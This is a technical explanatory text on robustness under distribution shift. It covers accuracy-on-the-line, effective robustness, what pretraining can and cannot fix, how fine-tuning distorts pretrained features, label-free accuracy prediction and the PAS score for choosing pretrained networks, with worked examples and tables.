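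The line is straight only when both axes are scaled by the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into the z-score below which that share of a normal distribution lies. It maps 50% to 0, 90% to 1.28 and 95% to 1.64.

Suppose the line goes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, the value in one of the simulations by Miller and colleagues. A model with 90% source accuracy is at 1.28 on the horizontal axis, so the line puts it at 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90 on the vertical axis, which is a target accuracy of 81.5%. Effective robustness is the target accuracy above this prediction. Here are four invented models, with all figures in percent or percentage points:

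| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Prediction from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from scratch | 90 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 0 |
| B, pretrained | 95 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| C, pretrained | 90 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 3.5 |
| D, pretrained | 80 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 2.8 |

Pretraining moved B up the line and lifted C above it. B has no effective robustness, but it has the highest target accuracy, so it is the best one to deploy. D is more robust than the line predicts but is still the worst choice. The drop from source to target accuracy does not distinguish moving along the line from rising above it, because it shrinks from 8.5 points for A to 7.5 for B even though B only moved along the line.

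Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Each class is a normal cloud of points with mean ±μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with unit weight vector θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the target, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these gives

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

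In a space of 100,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so θ·Δ is typically about 0.003. The last term nearly vanishes, which leaves a line with slope α/γ. The argument requires θ to be independent of Δ. In this model, coverage helps because pretraining data that contain information about the shift can break that independence, and the pretrained model can then rise above the line.

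Networks pretrained on ImageNet's class labels gave mixed results. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, or on the satellite pictures, they were more accurate on both domains but stayed on the line relating the two accuracies. On the animal cameras they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that pretraining helps with new cameras because ImageNet shows animals from many viewpoints, whereas satellite pictures all look straight down.

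Under some shifts, source and target accuracy don't follow a line closely enough to predict one from the other. On the tumour slides, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies anywhere from about 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises.

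### What pretraining can and cannot repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer a rule for when a pretrained model will depart from the linear trend between source and target accuracy. Pretraining helps with inputs unlike anything in the source, but not when the source labels contain a misleading pattern.

They prove it for logistic regression. The gradient of the loss on one example is a multiple of that example's input vector. Every training step therefore moves the weights only within the space W that the source inputs span, and the part of the starting weights at right angles to W never changes. If the loss has a minimum, training ends at

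w = w* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to W),

where w* depends only on the source data.

A classifier for book reviews might start with a pretrained weight of 1.5 on "sturdy", a word that none of the labelled book reviews contain. Fine-tuning on those reviews leaves the weight unchanged, so the classifier can use it on kitchen reviews. A promotion might also make 90% of the book reviews containing "gift" positive, while the other reviews are evenly split. If "gift" is unrelated to the other words, fine-tuning brings its weight to ln 9 ≈ 2.2 whether it starts at −1, 0 or 1. If only half of the target reviews containing "gift" are positive, the pretrained classifier gives the word too much weight, as does one trained from scratch.

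The theorem does not cover weight penalties, which would gradually pull the useful weight of 1.5 towards zero. It also doesn't guarantee that the starting weights are good. Harmful ones persist too, such as the domain marker's starting weight of 3 in the two-feature example.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks by altering ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuning CLIP and AugReg in three ways each. Two of the shifts, a colour tint that correlated with the label only in the source and a change in class frequencies, introduced no new kind of input. The other two introduced new kinds of input, a random tint that appeared only in the target and images turned upside down. Effective robustness was close to zero on the first two shifts and substantial on the others.

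Natural shifts usually mix both kinds, so they trained a domain classifier to split the target images into familiar ones, which could pass for source images, and unfamiliar ones, which could not. On sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, pretrained models gained far more effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. On ImageNet-V2, none of 55 pretrained models rose more than 1.80 points above the line set by 78 models trained from scratch, although the largest had a billion weights and had learned from 2 billion captioned images. ImageNet-V2 looks like ImageNet but may contain more hard examples, and pretraining does not remove that difficulty.

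Pretraining may still have helped on the familiar images. Effective robustness excludes gains along the line, which also benefit a developer. The evidence comes mostly from models that learned from captions or class labels, while the theorem applies to starting weights learned by any method.

Misleading patterns in the training data need a different remedy from pretraining, but the two work well together. In the CelebA collection of faces, 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men, so models tend to use gender to predict hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole collection had very little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of 64 images, all of women, that paired each picture with a copy in which the hair colour was changed. Fine-tuning CLIP on this set gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch needed many more of the edited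 pictures to reach similar accuracy. The pretrained features handled the unfamiliar faces, and the paired pictures removed gender as a cue.

On the satellite images, CLIP and a second method, which retrains only the last layer on data balanced across groups, corrected mostly different mistakes. Combining them corrected most of the mistakes that each had corrected alone.

### How fine-tuning damages good features

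Fine-tuning on source labels can distort pretrained features that already suit the target. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compare fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the features and trains only a new output layer. They prove for linear networks that, if the features are good and the shift is large, linear probing has lower target error than fine-tuning but higher source error.

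A network with two inputs shows the mechanism. Its output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the feature weights and v is the output layer. The correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has found b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network only needs v = 1 to be correct. In the source domain, x₂ is always 0, and the new output layer starts at v = 0.1.

- **Linear probing** changes only v, which rises to 1. The network is now correct everywhere.
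- **Fine-tuning** changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1. With small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −0.99, so training stops at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The source error is zero. But b₂ never received a gradient and is still 1, so the network multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1.

For a target input with x₁ = −0.9 and x₂ = 1, the correct score is 0.1. The fine-tuned network gives −0.9 + 0.79 = −0.11, which has the wrong sign. Fine-tuning changed the features for familiar inputs to fit a poor output layer but left the features for unfamiliar inputs unchanged.

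The remedy is to train the output layer first with the features frozen, then fine-tune everything. In the example, fine-tuning starts with v = 1 and no error, so the parameters don't change. On real data the features do need some adjustment, and fine-tuning recovers source accuracy that linear probing loses. Fine-tuning distorts the features less in this order because the output layer is already trained.

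The remedy preserves only what the model learned in pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included it among the three fine-tuning strategies in their synthetic tests, and it failed on the misleading tint, as did the other two. Using a pretrained model without fine-tuning avoids the damage. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks directly to the CIFAR-10 classes, the accuracies on the original and new test sets fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both. The networks still did worse on the new test set, so some of the drop must come from harder images.

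### Predicting target accuracy without labels

If models' source and target accuracies lie on a line, a developer who knows the line can predict any model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Fitting that line directly requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracies lie on a line, these agreement rates tend to lie on one with a similar slope, so a developer can fit the agreement line on unlabelled target images and use it in place of the accuracy line. The method is unreliable where accuracies do not lie close to a line, as on the tumour slides. It also cannot detect a mistake that every model shares, because the models still agree.

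Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, bound the loss of a classifier that uses contrastively learned features and scores an input by the dot product of its features with each class's average feature vector. They assume that each class average moves by at most ε between pretraining and use. The bound is the rescaled contrastive loss plus a penalty for the shift that grows at most linearly with ε. If features have length at most 1 and the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, moving every class average by 0.1 adds at most 0.2.

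This result is less useful for prediction than it sounds. It concerns performance with target labels rather than transfer error, because the classifier uses the new domain's class averages, which take labels to compute. The proof also averages the loss over inputs from the pretraining classes and shifts only the class averages. The main theorem subtracts the largest possible value of the shift term, but a safe upper bound would need to subtract the smallest.

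### Choosing a pretrained model

Developers can now choose among a great many pretrained networks, and trying adaptation with each is slow. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, propose a score to compute beforehand. It takes four steps:

1. Run the source and target images through the pretrained network and scale each feature vector to length 1.
2. For each class, find the centre of the source vectors.
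3. For each target image, measure the cosine distance to the nearest centre, d₁, and to the second nearest, d₂.
4. Average (d₂ − d₁)/d₂ over the target images.

An image at distances 0.3 and 0.5 from its two nearest source classes scores 0.4, and one at 0.45 and 0.5 scores 0.1. A high average means most target images are clearly closer to one source class than to any other.

Diniz and colleagues compared the score with published accuracies of many adaptation methods on four image benchmarks. Across all combinations of source, target and network, its rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.88. For the proxy A-distance, with the sign reversed so that closer domains score higher, it was −0.16. Averaging their Office-Home results over the 12 transfers shows why the distance fails:

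| Pretrained network | Target accuracy after adaptation | Proxy A-distance | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.6% | 1.68 | 0.18 |
| DeiT-Small | 75.4% | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| DeiT-Base | 80.9% | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| ViT-Small | 80.2% | 1.74 | 0.24 |
| ViT-Base | 84.1% | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| Swin-Base | 87.8% | 1.76 | 0.31 |

The networks that transfer best make the domains slightly easier to tell apart, as denoising autoencoders did on product reviews in 2011. On Office-31, a domain classifier separated every pair of domains perfectly using Swin-Base features, yet transfer accuracy was between 86% and 100%. The distance between domains can still help in choosing a source for a given network, though not in choosing the network. With ResNet-50 on Office-Home, closer sources transferred better, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

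PAS is better at this but far from reliable. In the table it ranks ViT-Base above Swin-Base, although Swin-Base was almost 4 points more accurate, and DeiT-Small above DeiT-Base, although DeiT-Base was more than 5 points more accurate. These gaps are approximate because the published results for each network come from different sets of adaptation methods. The overall correlation of 0.88 is also partly due to pooling easy and hard benchmarks. It was 0.56 within DomainNet and 0.60 within ImageCLEF. Diniz and colleagues compared networks under the same adaptation method on only two transfers.

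Unlike the A-distance, PAS depends on the direction of transfer. That matters because adaptation with ResNet-50 reached 70.8% from clip art to photographs but only 58.9% in the reverse direction. In this case, though, PAS is higher for the harder direction, at 0.17 against 0.15.

The score also treats the nearest source class as the right one. ImageCLEF pictures often contain several objects, and a picture labelled for one of them can lie very close to the centre of another class, which gives a wrong prediction a high score. Features that placed every target class next to the wrong source class would score as well as features that matched the classes correctly.
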